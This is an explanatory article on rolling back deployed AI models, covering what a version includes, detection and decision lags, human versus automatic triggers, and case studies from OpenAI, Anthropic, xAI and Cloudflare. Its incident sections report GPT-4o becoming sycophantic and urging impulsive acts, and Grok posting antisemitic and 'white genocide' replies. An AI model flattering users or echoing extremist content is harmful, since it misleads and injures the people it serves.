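# Automatic and human-triggered rollback of deployed AI models

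## What a rollback reverses and what holding the trigger means

A rollback returns a running service to an earlier version after a change has made it worse. Software companies do this routinely, and companies that serve AI models to the public now do it too. Rollback is harder to apply to AI models than to websites because a decline is harder to detect. A broken website returns errors that a monitoring program can count, whereas a model that has got worse usually keeps giving prompt, grammatical answers of lower quality. Someone or something has to notice the decline and order the rollback. The power to start a rollback is called the trigger, and a person, a fixed rule or an AI system can hold it.

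Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change that the company reversed after four days. In April 2026, Anthropic was preparing its programming assistant, Claude Code, for a new Claude model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before every user's request. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (the steps at which it runs a program or opens a file) and to 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss in performance. But users had been complaining since early March that Claude Code was getting worse, and engineers investigating the complaints began removing prompt lines to see what each one did, using a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the new line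 on 20 April.

### What a version consists of

The April case shows that a model's version includes more than its weights, the numbers fixed by training. The new line went out on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who saw quality fall that week had good reason to suspect the new model. But the test found the same 3% drop in the older Opus 4.6, so going back to the old weights while keeping the line would not have fixed the problem.

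A version is everything that determines a deployed model's behaviour: the weights, the system prompt, the reasoning and sampling settings (how long the model works before it answers, and how much chance affects its choice of words), the input and output filters, the routing of requests between models, and the serving code. A change to any of these makes a new version, even if the product's name stays the same.

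A one-line prompt edit can matter as much as new weights because the model reads that line with every request. The edit needs no training run and can reach every user in a single release. Its effects are also hard to predict from its wording. Anthropic says Opus 4.7's wordiness is part of what makes it better at hard problems, so a seemingly stylistic instruction to be brief may well have made its work worse.

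The complaints also had two earlier causes, neither of them in the model's weights. On 4 March Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the program look frozen. On 26 March it had shipped a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug made the clearing repeat at every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the software around the models was to blame, not the models themselves.

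Most incidents at Google follow a push of new program code or new configuration, according to Google's *Canarying Releases*. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2021), told the US standards agency NIST that its configuration values go through release pipelines with the same automatic rollback as program code. System prompts should have at least the same release process and automatic rollback as configuration in ordinary software.

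### Three causes of behavioural drift

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a deployed model responds, intended or not. A regression is a change in behaviour that makes the service worse by a stated standard. Much drift is not regression. For example, a model may refuse more requests this month because its developer wanted it to.

Drift can come from the operator deploying new weights. It can come from a change in settings or serving code, as in all three Claude Code cases. It can also come from a change in what users ask, even when the deployed version stays the same. For example, an assistant for tax questions might give more wrong answers in the week a new tax form comes out because it handles the new questions badly.

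A rollback fixes drift caused by an update or changed settings, because it removes the version that contains the cause. It would not fix the tax assistant's errors unless last month's version happened to be better at this month's questions. The operator would also lose the newer version's improvements, and might lose days believing the problem was solved.

Running the old and new versions side by side on the same day's traffic is a better way to separate these causes than comparing behaviour before and after a release, which is unreliable. Google gives the example of a Monday release, where a before-and-after comparison may set business-day traffic against weekend traffic from people who use the service quite differently. If only the new version does badly in the side-by-side run, the change is probably the cause. If both versions get worse together, the cause is probably outside the new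 version, although a bad new version can also damage the old one if they share a database or other machinery.

Customers who build products on another company's model can roll back only their own prompts and code. The supplier may change the weights, safety policies or serving systems without changing the address customers use to reach the model. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out that an outsider cannot tell which of these has changed, or whether a difference in output is only the model's normal randomness. In their trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect a silent change in the serving system, but with three to five runs per prompt, chance could also explain the result. As a partial remedy, some suppliers offer pinned versions, which are dated model versions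 that the customer selects and the supplier promises not to change.

### Rollback and the other remedies

Rollback is one of several remedies. Another is to fix forward, which means keeping the current version and repairing it with a further change. Anthropic fixed the caching bug forward, with corrected code on 10 April, and reversed the other two changes. Reverting one component is a rollback only if everything else has stayed the same, which was not the case for Opus 4.7 users. That model had launched with the brevity instruction already in its prompt, so for them the 20 April release produced a combination that had never been in public use.

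The standard argument for rolling back before attempting a repair comes from *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017), which draws on Google's experience. An engineer who writes a repair while managers wait and users complain will make mistakes. Google had often seen such repairs fail to fix the original fault or make matters worse, and even a successful one takes the service further from a properly tested state. So the team that made the release rolls back on reasonable suspicion and investigates afterwards, and nobody treats the request as an attack on the author of the change. This approach assumes that an earlier version is safe to return to and that losing the new version's benefits for a while is tolerable. When Anthropic restored high reasoning effort, for example, it gave up the shorter waits that had been its reason for reducing the effort.

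A temporary prompt patch is a quick way of fixing forward, in which the operator adds an instruction telling the model to stop the new behavior. OpenAI tried this in April 2025 after an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users, and then withdrew the update. But a patch is itself a new, barely tested version, and the Claude Code case shows that a single plausible instruction can cause problems.

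Halting a rollout stops a new version from reaching more users but leaves it in place for those who already have it. A full shutdown removes both the faulty behaviour and the service, which makes sense when no available version is safe to run. An operator can also take measures narrower than a shutdown, such as blocking one abusive user or moving traffic away from a faulty site. It can switch off a single feature by changing a setting, without going back to an earlier version, as AWS recommends for features that have such a setting.

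Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, groups rollback with these last measures as actions engineers can take to reduce damage in many kinds of outage before they fully understand the fault. Mace calls rollback probably the most common of these actions. Engineers still need to do some diagnosis first. Moving traffic to another site is pointless if a bad release is about to arrive there too, and by the same reasoning a rollback is pointless if the problem comes from a change in users' questions.

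### Harm and the three lags

How much damage a regression does depends on how bad it is and how long it lasts. As a rough identity:

**harm ≈ harm per hour × (detection lag + decision lag + execution lag)**

Detection lag is the time from a change to the recognition of a regression, decision lag is the time from that recognition to the order to reverse the change, and execution lag is the time from the order to the completed reversal. Taylor (2019), in *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles*, similarly uses time to detect, time to mitigate, and how steeply users' satisfaction falls in the meantime. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* measures detection from the start of the impact to when an operator can see the incident. Here detection ends with recognition instead, because the operator of an AI model can see signs of a problem without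 recognizing a regression. Anthropic, for example, could see complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problem.

Rollback of the three Claude Code changes was delayed at different stages. The brevity line lasted four days, nearly all of it detection lag, since Anthropic reverted it as soon as a test showed the drop. The lower reasoning effort lasted 34 days. Users reported a loss of intelligence soon after it began, but Anthropic first tried making the setting easier to see and change. Most users stayed on the default, and the company reversed it on 7 April, so much of that time looks like decision lag. The caching bug lasted 15 days, and Anthropic spent more than a week of that finding and confirming the cause. An operator willing to roll back without an explanation can skip some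 of that work, but only if it knows which change to suspect. In this case, two unrelated experiments were hiding the bug from Anthropic's engineers.

An automatic trigger mainly shortens the time between detecting a fault and deciding to roll back. Suppose a fault crashes the service, and monitoring takes 5 minutes to detect it, people take 3 hours to act, and the reversal takes 10 minutes. An instant decision would remove 92% of the harm. If a subtle loss of quality instead goes unrecognised for 90 hours, with 3 hours to decide and 1 hour to reverse, an instant decision would remove only about 3%. The trigger cannot act until an alarm goes off, and AWS's instructions warn that automatic rollback in Amazon's service for deploying machine-learning models does not work unless the customer has set up alarms. The usual alarms track errors and delays, which may not reveal a loss of quality. A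 prompt that shortens answers, for example, might even have reduced delays.

Operators can also reduce the harm a faulty version does per hour before it is detected. A canary is a small share of traffic that gets the new version first, so that operators can compare it with the old one. In Google's example, a release that fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic produces an overall error rate of 1%. A bake period is a set time during which the operator watches a new version before it reaches more users, to catch faults that develop slowly. Both limit harm per hour, but they also slow detection because a small share of traffic yields less evidence per hour.

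Two measures describe how good the detection is. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, and recall is the share of real regressions that raise an alarm; Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines both in terms of events significant enough to warrant a response. If ten alarms sound in a year and four are true, precision is 40%. If five regressions occurred that year and the alarms caught those four, recall is 80%. (These figures too are illustrative.)

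The identity doesn't account for the downsides of unnecessary rollbacks, which low precision makes more frequent. It also leaves out harm that continues after a rollback. Traffic returns to the old version at once, as the software-architecture site arc42 notes, but whatever the new version wrote to a shared database stays there.

### Five ways to hold the trigger

Operators can divide the decision to roll back a model between people and machines in at least five ways. "Machine" here means either a fixed rule, such as a limit on the error rate, or an AI system that evaluates the model's answers.

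1. **A person decides unaided**, from complaints, test results or whatever else comes to hand.
2. **A machine recommends** a rollback, and nothing happens until a person agrees.
3. **A machine halts the rollout and a person decides on reversal.** The new version stops spreading, but users who already have it keep it.
4. **A machine reverses unless a person vetoes in time.** The length of the veto window sets an upper limit on the decision lag.
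5. **A machine reverses and reports**, and people review the decision afterwards.

These arrangements differ more in what happens when nobody responds than in how much they automate. If the engineer on call is asleep, a recommendation to roll back changes nothing, and a halted rollout leaves the regression with everyone it has already reached. Under a veto arrangement, traffic returns to the previous version unless someone objects. False alarms also have different effects. A false recommendation wastes someone's attention, and enough of them cause alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alarms as alarms accumulate. A false automatic rollback takes a good version out of service. If the team releases that version again and the alarm sounds again, the result is flapping, or repeated switching between two versions.

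The scale adapts the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank set out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Their levels run from a computer that offers no help to one that acts without regard to the operator. The unaided person is at the first level, the machine that recommends an action at about the fourth, the machine that acts unless a person vetoes it at the sixth, and the machine that acts and then reports at the seventh. At the top three levels, the computer reports only on request, at its own discretion or not at all. These levels are unsuitable for rollbacks because a team that never hears of the reversal will ship the same fault again.

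Halting a rollout while a person decides whether to reverse it does not fit any one of the ten levels, because it automates one action and leaves the other to a human. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The first two correspond roughly to detection lag, the third to decision lag and the fourth to execution lag.

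A rollback can run automatically without starting automatically, though the two are often confused. Amazon's rollbacks do both. The alarm that pages the on-call engineer also starts the rollback if a release is in progress, and according to AWS the rollback is often under way before the engineer gets involved. Mace instead wants a panic button that any on-call engineer feels comfortable pressing at the slightest suspicion that it might help. The engineer decides whether to roll back, which may take only a minute, and the rollback then runs automatically.

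## How long published AI regressions took to find and reverse

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Cloudflare are among the few companies that have published enough to time a regression in an AI model, at least partly. Their accounts give a rough idea of how long detection, decision and execution took. The dates come from the companies and are mostly accurate only to the day. None of the companies reported the three lags separately, so several of the splits below are estimates, and for some incidents only the total is available.

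### GPT-4o: five days, after favourable tests

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff spent the next two days monitoring early use and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to limit the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI was trying to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

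Detection took about three days from when the first users received the update, the decision to roll back took less than one, and the rollback itself took about one. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, so each day affected many people. OpenAI had expanded the release from a small test group to all users in about a day, so everyone already had the new version during the two days OpenAI spent monitoring it. Monitoring it at 5% of traffic for the same two days would have exposed a twentieth as many people, although staff might have needed longer to see the problem.

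Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of questions. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and a model that agrees too readily with an ordinary user would pass them.

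The A/B test was also weak because it measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of ratings. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, that bias can make a model more flattering in training and then make the result look like an improvement in testing. OpenAI thinks that training on these ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main training signal that had held flattery in check. It had tested many of the training changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial alone.

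Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. This is a good reason to take testers' doubts seriously, but it comes with hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to know whether holding back every update that feels slightly off would have been wise, or would also have stopped some of the other major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year.

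### Claude in 2025: three overlapping bugs

Anthropic had a harder problem that summer, because three bugs in the systems that run Claude overlapped. Users began complaining in early August, and by late August the complaints were frequent and persistent enough that the company opened an investigation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives dates for each bug and its fix.

The first error, in routing, began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing some servers to handle inputs of up to a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and some ordinary requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to those servers by mistake. The error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, misrouted many more, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed corrected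 routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. The correction took another 12 days, until 16 September, to reach all of the company's own platforms and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and it was still being rolled out to Amazon's Bedrock when Anthropic published the postmortem.

The average share of misrouted requests understates the effect on some users because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, while others saw normal performance, and the reports that reached Anthropic contradicted each other. An alarm on average quality would have had only a small change to detect. If, for example, a misrouted request was 10 percentage points more likely to fail, misrouting 0.8% of traffic would raise the overall failure rate by 0.08 points,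 which ordinary variation would easily hide. Even misrouting 16% would raise it by only 1.6 points.

Corrupted output began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that run Claude on Google's TPU chips. The model occasionally picked very unlikely tokens, such as a Thai word in the middle of an English answer or an obvious syntax error in a program. Anthropic identified the fault and rolled back the change on 2 September, eight days later, but the corruption had already ended on 28 August for the larger Opus models. Willison quotes a notice from Anthropic's status page about a 56.5-hour decline in Opus 4.1, which ended at 02:00 UTC that day. According to the notice, the cause was a new release of the inference stack (the software that runs the model), which Anthropic had rolled back for Opus 4.1 and was rolling back for Opus 4.

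The dates match so closely that these are probably the same fault. If so, Anthropic rolled back the models where it had recognised the problem but left Sonnet 4 on the bad release for about five more days. An operator that shares serving code among several models should probably check all of them when one regresses.

A bug in token selection appeared at almost the same time. Anthropic dates the change that exposed it to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another. The system chooses each token from the most probable candidates, which Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find. That method sometimes produced completely wrong results, but only for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). A workaround written in December 2024 for a different symptom had been hiding the bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had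 fixed the underlying cause.

This bug was very hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed depending on which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, nine or ten days after it went out. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug. It also rolled back Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although a long investigation had failed to reproduce the bug there. In a status notice that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, Anthropic had said that the answers of both Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 had got worse. Anthropic could not determine exactly which models had the bug, and it was right to reverse the change without waiting to find out.

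Before a release, Anthropic usually ran benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and a canary deployment, but none of these caught the bugs. Anthropic gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test of the finished task may show nothing unusual. Privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not see some of the examples they needed. The bugs also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

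The failure on 29 August seems the most avoidable of these. Negative reports jumped, but staff did not immediately link them to the load-balancing change because it was routine. Under the practice Hilton describes at Google, where a team rolls back on reasonable suspicion, they could have reversed the change first and investigated afterwards. The routing error would have remained, but probably at a rate closer to its earlier 0.8%.

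### Claude Code in 2026: a slow decision and slow diagnosis

The delays in the three Claude Code regressions of spring 2026 had different causes. The longest, 34 days, followed the change of the default reasoning effort to medium. Anthropic's internal tests had already shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic considered this a good tradeoff and explained its reasons to users in a dialog inside the program.

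Anthropic knew on the day of the release that quality had dropped, but took weeks to decide that the loss mattered more than the time saved. Better monitoring could have measured how many users disliked the change, but a person would still have had to choose between speed and quality. The complaints that followed were also a one-sided sample, since users content with quicker answers had little reason to write in.

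The 15-day caching bug is more like the serving bugs of 2025. It got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which few tests are likely to imitate. The two experiments that hid it were an internal one on message queuing and a change in how the program displayed the model's thinking. The second suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that staff generally used different builds from customers.

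The bug did have one symptom that software could count, a rise in cache misses. Claude Code caches the part of a conversation it has already processed, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. The bug kept deleting old reasoning from the conversation, so later requests no longer matched the cache and the system had to process them again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. The company manages its cache use carefully but does not mention an alarm for cache misses. An alarm on the rise in misses after the 26 March release might have led engineers to the fault sooner than complaints about a forgetful model did.

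Anthropic later tested its AI code reviewer on the faulty change. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code, but not when it ran on Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was released three weeks after the bug, too late to prevent it, but the result suggests that AI review will catch some regressions before they reach users that would now need a rollback.

The word-limit prompt lasted only four days, partly by luck. Engineers found the 3% drop because they were already investigating complaints that had begun weeks before the prompt was added. Without those complaints, nobody would have had a reason to recheck the prompt, because it had passed its tests.

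InfoQ also cites a Reddit user who said the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, which would mean the reversal was incomplete. The evidence is thin because the phrases the user quotes, such as "short and concise", do not come from the line with the 25-word and 100-word limits. They may belong to other instructions that Anthropic never said it would remove. Customers could settle such questions more easily if they could see which version of the prompt they were using.

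### Grok: hours instead of weeks

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts publicly on the social network X, so when it misbehaves, thousands of people can see it at once. Both of its best-known incidents in 2025 ended within a day.

According to xAI's account, quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours, and 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) also says it lasted a few hours. xAI published its explanation late the next day. It said it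 had reversed the change and admitted that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Those few hours cannot be divided among the three lags because there is no precise time for recognition or reversal.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement on the July incident. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that Grok depends on reintroduced obsolete instructions, and Grok began to post antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Staff noticed on the morning of 8 July, and xAI disabled the bot at around 3 p.m., when the update had been live for 16 hours. If "morning" means between 6 a.m. and noon, detection took 7 to 13 hours, and shutting Grok down took another 3 to 9.

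xAI began investigating at once. By removing instructions and running experiments, it eventually traced the behaviour to a few lines. One told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post that it was answering, which led it to echo extremist users. This was useful for the repair. But nobody needed to know the responsible lines in order to switch off the replies, and the replies were doing the damage. xAI then fixed forward, removing the obsolete code and restructuring the system, and did not simply return to the version of 6 July.

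xAI blames the obsolete instructions from the 7 July update. PolitiFact notes that xAI had also edited Grok's public system prompt over the preceding holiday weekend, telling the bot to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. If that edit also contributed, a rollback would have had to undo it as well as the 7 July update to remove the whole cause.

### Cloudflare in 2026, and two ordinary outages

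A case from the second half of 2026 escaped notice in much the same way, but it was more serious than a drop in quality because it leaked data. It happened on Workers AI, a service that runs AI models for customers of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) traces the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, the open-source program that served the model.

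*GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Cloudflare had set the model to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the machines that process prompts had memory for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the gap before launch and expected SGLang to reject longer prompts with an error, but SGLang accepted them. The memory still held material from earlier requests, since programs of this kind usually overwrite old data without clearing it first. As a result, 155 answers between 27 August and 9 September contained text from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's tests before launch had checked the status codes that servers use to report success or failure, and these requests counted as successes.

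An outside security researcher reported the fault on 8 September, according to Baba Aissa (2026), in *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d’IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu*. Cloudflare fixed it in Workers AI the next day. Detection therefore took about 12 days, and deciding on and making the repair took about one. Since the mismatch dated from before the launch, Cloudflare may have had no earlier version of this model's service without the fault to roll back to. The quick alternatives would have been to block prompts above the safe length or withdraw the model.

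Faults that produce errors come to light much sooner than the Claude quality regressions, which took days or weeks to recognise. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to fail at 17:23 UTC, and Anthropic posted a public notice six minutes later (*Elevated errors across many models*, 2026). A first fix at 18:00 left Opus 4.8 still failing, and the incident ended at 19:20. On 22 September, another wave of errors began at 00:50 UTC. Anthropic posted a notice at 00:57 and identified the cause at 01:17, and the incident ended at 02:10 (*Elevated errors for multiple models*, 2026). Anthropic did not publish the cause of either outage, so it is unclear whether a rollback ended them or would have ended them sooner.

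Companies also withdrew AI products quickly that summer. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, reports that an AI feature in Google Earth lasted a day and a photo tool on Instagram a week. Both were new features with no better earlier version, so their withdrawals were shutdowns and provide little evidence about regressions.

### User complaints as evidence

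Complaints played a part in most of these discoveries, but they do not establish on their own that a model has got worse, so a surge of them is not enough reason to start a rollback. In early August 2025, Anthropic could not tell the first reports from normal variation in feedback. Only one of the three bugs existed then, and it affected 0.8% of requests to one model, so many of the people complaining may never have encountered it. Models make mistakes even when they are working normally, and someone who has just read that Claude is getting worse will be quicker to see the next mistake as proof.

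Complaints are also a poor guide to the cause of a regression. In 2025 some users accused Anthropic of deliberately reducing quality to save money. The company denied this, and the investigation found three bugs. In 2026, InfoQ reports, a commenter on the forum Hacker News suspected that Anthropic had trimmed idle sessions to cut costs, not because of waiting times as it had said. Neither theory would have helped an engineer identify which change to reverse. A lack of complaints does not prove that a model is working properly, either. One Reddit user pointed out that people working interactively can notice a drop in quality and correct for it, but in an automated pipeline it may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

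An audit by Stella Laurenzo, also described by InfoQ, is much stronger evidence than a complaint because it counts behaviour, which other people can check. Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's thinking. Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it towards editing straight away, and it reasoned less deeply. Some of the difference between the periods could be due to a change in the work Claude was doing, and Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm every claim in the audit. But the symptoms closely match the three causes that the company found.

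Complaints were most useful when they included something an engineer could test. Anthropic gives much of the credit for finding the 2026 faults to users who submitted feedback through the program or posted specific, reproducible examples. A surge of complaints is a good reason to run more tests and check recent changes. If the only recent change is small and easy to undo, the surge may also be reason enough to undo it.

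### The lags compared

The table lists the lags for each incident, combining two lags where the company's dates do not separate them. For the two outages, the time to the public notice is an upper limit on the detection time, since staff must have known of the errors before they wrote the notice. The last column indicates whether an automatic trigger would have fired if the operator had connected one to the signals it was already using.

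| Incident | Detection lag | Decision lag | Execution lag | Total | Would an automatic trigger have fired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 3 days | Under 1 day | About 1 day | About 5 days | No. Offline and A/B tests were favourable |
| Claude routing error, 2025 | 30 days, with decision | See detection | At least 12 days | At least 42 days | No. Tests did not show the decline |
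| Claude corrupted output, 2025: Opus 4.1 | Not separable | Not separable | Not separable | 56.5 hours | No. Tests did not look for stray characters |
| Claude corrupted output, 2025: Sonnet 4 | About 8 days | Same day | Same day | About 8 days | No, for the same reason |
| Claude token selection, 2025 | Most of the total | Not separable | Not separable | 9–10 days (Haiku 3.5), 17–18 days (Opus 3) | No. The fault was intermittent |
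| Claude Code reasoning effort, 2026 | Short | Most of the total | Not published | 34 days | Perhaps, on a drop that Anthropic had already accepted |
| Claude Code caching bug, 2026 | Most of the total, with diagnosis | Not separable | Not published | 15 days | No on quality tests; perhaps on cache misses |
| Claude Code word limit, 2026 | About 4 days | Almost none | Same day | 4 days | No. The original tests showed no drop |
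| Grok, May 2025 | Not separable | Not separable | Not separable | A few hours | Unlikely |
| Grok, July 2025 | 7–13 hours | 3–9 hours, with execution | See decision | 16 hours, to shutdown | Unlikely |
| Cloudflare GLM-5.3, 2026 | About 12 days | About 1 day, with execution | See decision | About 13 days | No. The requests counted as successes |
| Claude outage, June 2026 | At most 6 minutes | 111 minutes, with execution | See decision | 117 minutes | Yes, on the error rate |
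| Claude outage, September 2026 | At most 7 minutes | 73 minutes, with execution | See decision | 80 minutes | Yes, on the error rate |

Automatic rollback would clearly have helped only in the two outages. In most of the other cases, the signals in use were normal or favourable, so an automatic system acting on them would have done nothing. With GPT-4o, a rule based on user approval would probably have kept the new version. A rule based on intelligence scores might well have reversed the reasoning-effort change, but this would have overturned a decision that people had made deliberately with the same figures in front of them.

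Grok's main safeguards were technical staff and feedback from X users. An automatic check for hateful language might have caught the July posts within minutes, but to reverse the fault it would have had to be linked to the change that caused it. Amazon's automatic rollback, for example, starts when an alarm goes off during a release. The May edit had bypassed xAI's review of prompt changes, and the July fault came from an update to code elsewhere in the system, so a trigger that monitored only approved releases of Grok itself could have missed both. Similarly, the load-balancing change that multiplied Claude's routing error was a routine operation that few people would consider a new version of the model.

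Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters, which would probably have caught the corrupted output. The wider tests that revealed the word-limit prompt's effect in April would have caught it before launch if they had been run enough times to distinguish a 3% drop from chance. It is harder to think of a simple check that would have found the token-selection bug.

The table overrepresents faults that automatic triggers missed, so it can't be used to estimate how often those triggers fail. Companies publish long postmortems mainly when a regression has got past their alarms and users have complained in public. If an alarm stops a bad release in its canary after ten minutes, few customers notice and the company has little reason to write about it. The table also omits regressions that nobody ever noticed. Estimating how often automatic triggers succeed would require operators'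 internal records of every release they halted or reversed, including the reversals that turned out to be unnecessary.

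## Keeping an earlier version that is safe to return to

A rollback needs an earlier version that still exists, still works with the systems around it and can take over the traffic. Operators can check all of this before a release, while there is time to fix problems. If they discover a problem during an incident, the rollback takes longer or causes another incident. Sandeep Pokkunuri, an engineer at AWS, writes that Amazon tries to avoid "one-way doors", choices that are hard to reverse, and that its teams prepare fully for a rollback before every deployment.

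### Storing the old version whole, with room to run it

Operators need to store every part of a version, not just its weights. If the parts are stored in separate systems, each with its own history, an engineer has to work out during an incident which prompt belonged with which weights. It is safer to keep one record per release that identifies every part exactly, and to have the rollback restore everything in the record.

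Old settings can also stop being valid. Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards reject non-default values of three sampling settings (temperature, top-p and top-k), according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. A customer who deletes these settings to adopt Opus 4.7 and then goes back to Opus 4.6 without restoring them will have the old weights but not the old behaviour. Prompts can also disappear. OpenAI stored reusable prompts for its customers but scheduled that feature to shut down on 30 November 2026 and told them to move the text into their own code. A customer who missed the notice could lose an old prompt while the model it was written for was still available.

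The old version also needs computers, and large models occupy many specialised chips. An operator that uses all its chips for the new version must reload the old weights before it can roll back. Keeping both versions ready costs more, but rolling back then only requires redirecting traffic. Microsoft offers both approaches to customers who reserve capacity on Azure, its cloud service. Azure can replace the model in place over 20 to 30 minutes, or the customer can set up the new model beside the old one, move the traffic and delete the old one later. The second option is better for customers who may want to go back. OpenAI's full rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025, by comparison, took about 24 hours.

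Old models also disappear because capacity is limited. Anthropic retires models to make room for new ones. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers already using them, to ensure it had enough capacity for old and new work.

### Data that both versions can read

After a rollback, the old version may be unable to read data that the new version has written. AWS found that the most common obstacle to rolling back is a change of protocol, the agreed format or timing of what programs store and send. Suppose a release starts compressing data before saving it. The old version cannot decompress the data, so rolling back is unsafe after the first write. Changing a time interval can also make rollback unsafe. If two servers signal each other every five seconds to show they are running, and a release lengthens the interval to ten, a server on the old version will treat its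 partner as down and close the connection.

Amazon splits such a change into two deployments. Pokkunuri's example is a service that stores data as XML and needs to switch to JSON. The first deployment, called Prepare, lets every server read JSON, but they all keep writing XML. The second, Activate, makes them write JSON.

| Version | Reads | Writes | Safe to return to |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, the original | XML | XML | Not applicable |
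| V2, after Prepare | XML and JSON | XML | V1 |
| V3, after Activate | XML and JSON | JSON | V2, but not V1 |

Going back from V3 to V2 is safe because V2 can read the JSON that V3 has written. V1 can't, so before activating the new format, the team must be confident that it won't need V1 again. For this reason, Amazon usually leaves a bake period of a few days between deploying V2 and deploying V3. Its engineers also check that every server has received V2, since any server still on V1 would fail when it tried to read JSON. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers have updated. The engineers can drop support for XML only after rewriting every old record.

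If separate services read and write the data, the order of the changes also matters. Amazon generally updates the readers first when deploying a new format and reverts the writers first when rolling back, so that no service receives data it cannot read.

### Tool calls, memory and unfinished sessions

The two-phase method also suits models that use tools. The model writes each tool call as structured text, and a separate program reads the text and carries out the call. On 17 September 2026, Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent, which writes and runs code, and changed the agent's tool calls. The old version saved a file by calling `write_file` with a `path` and `content`. The new one calls `write_to_file` with inputs including `TargetFile` and `CodeContent`. It also edits a file by replacing a range of lines, whereas the old version rewrote the whole file.

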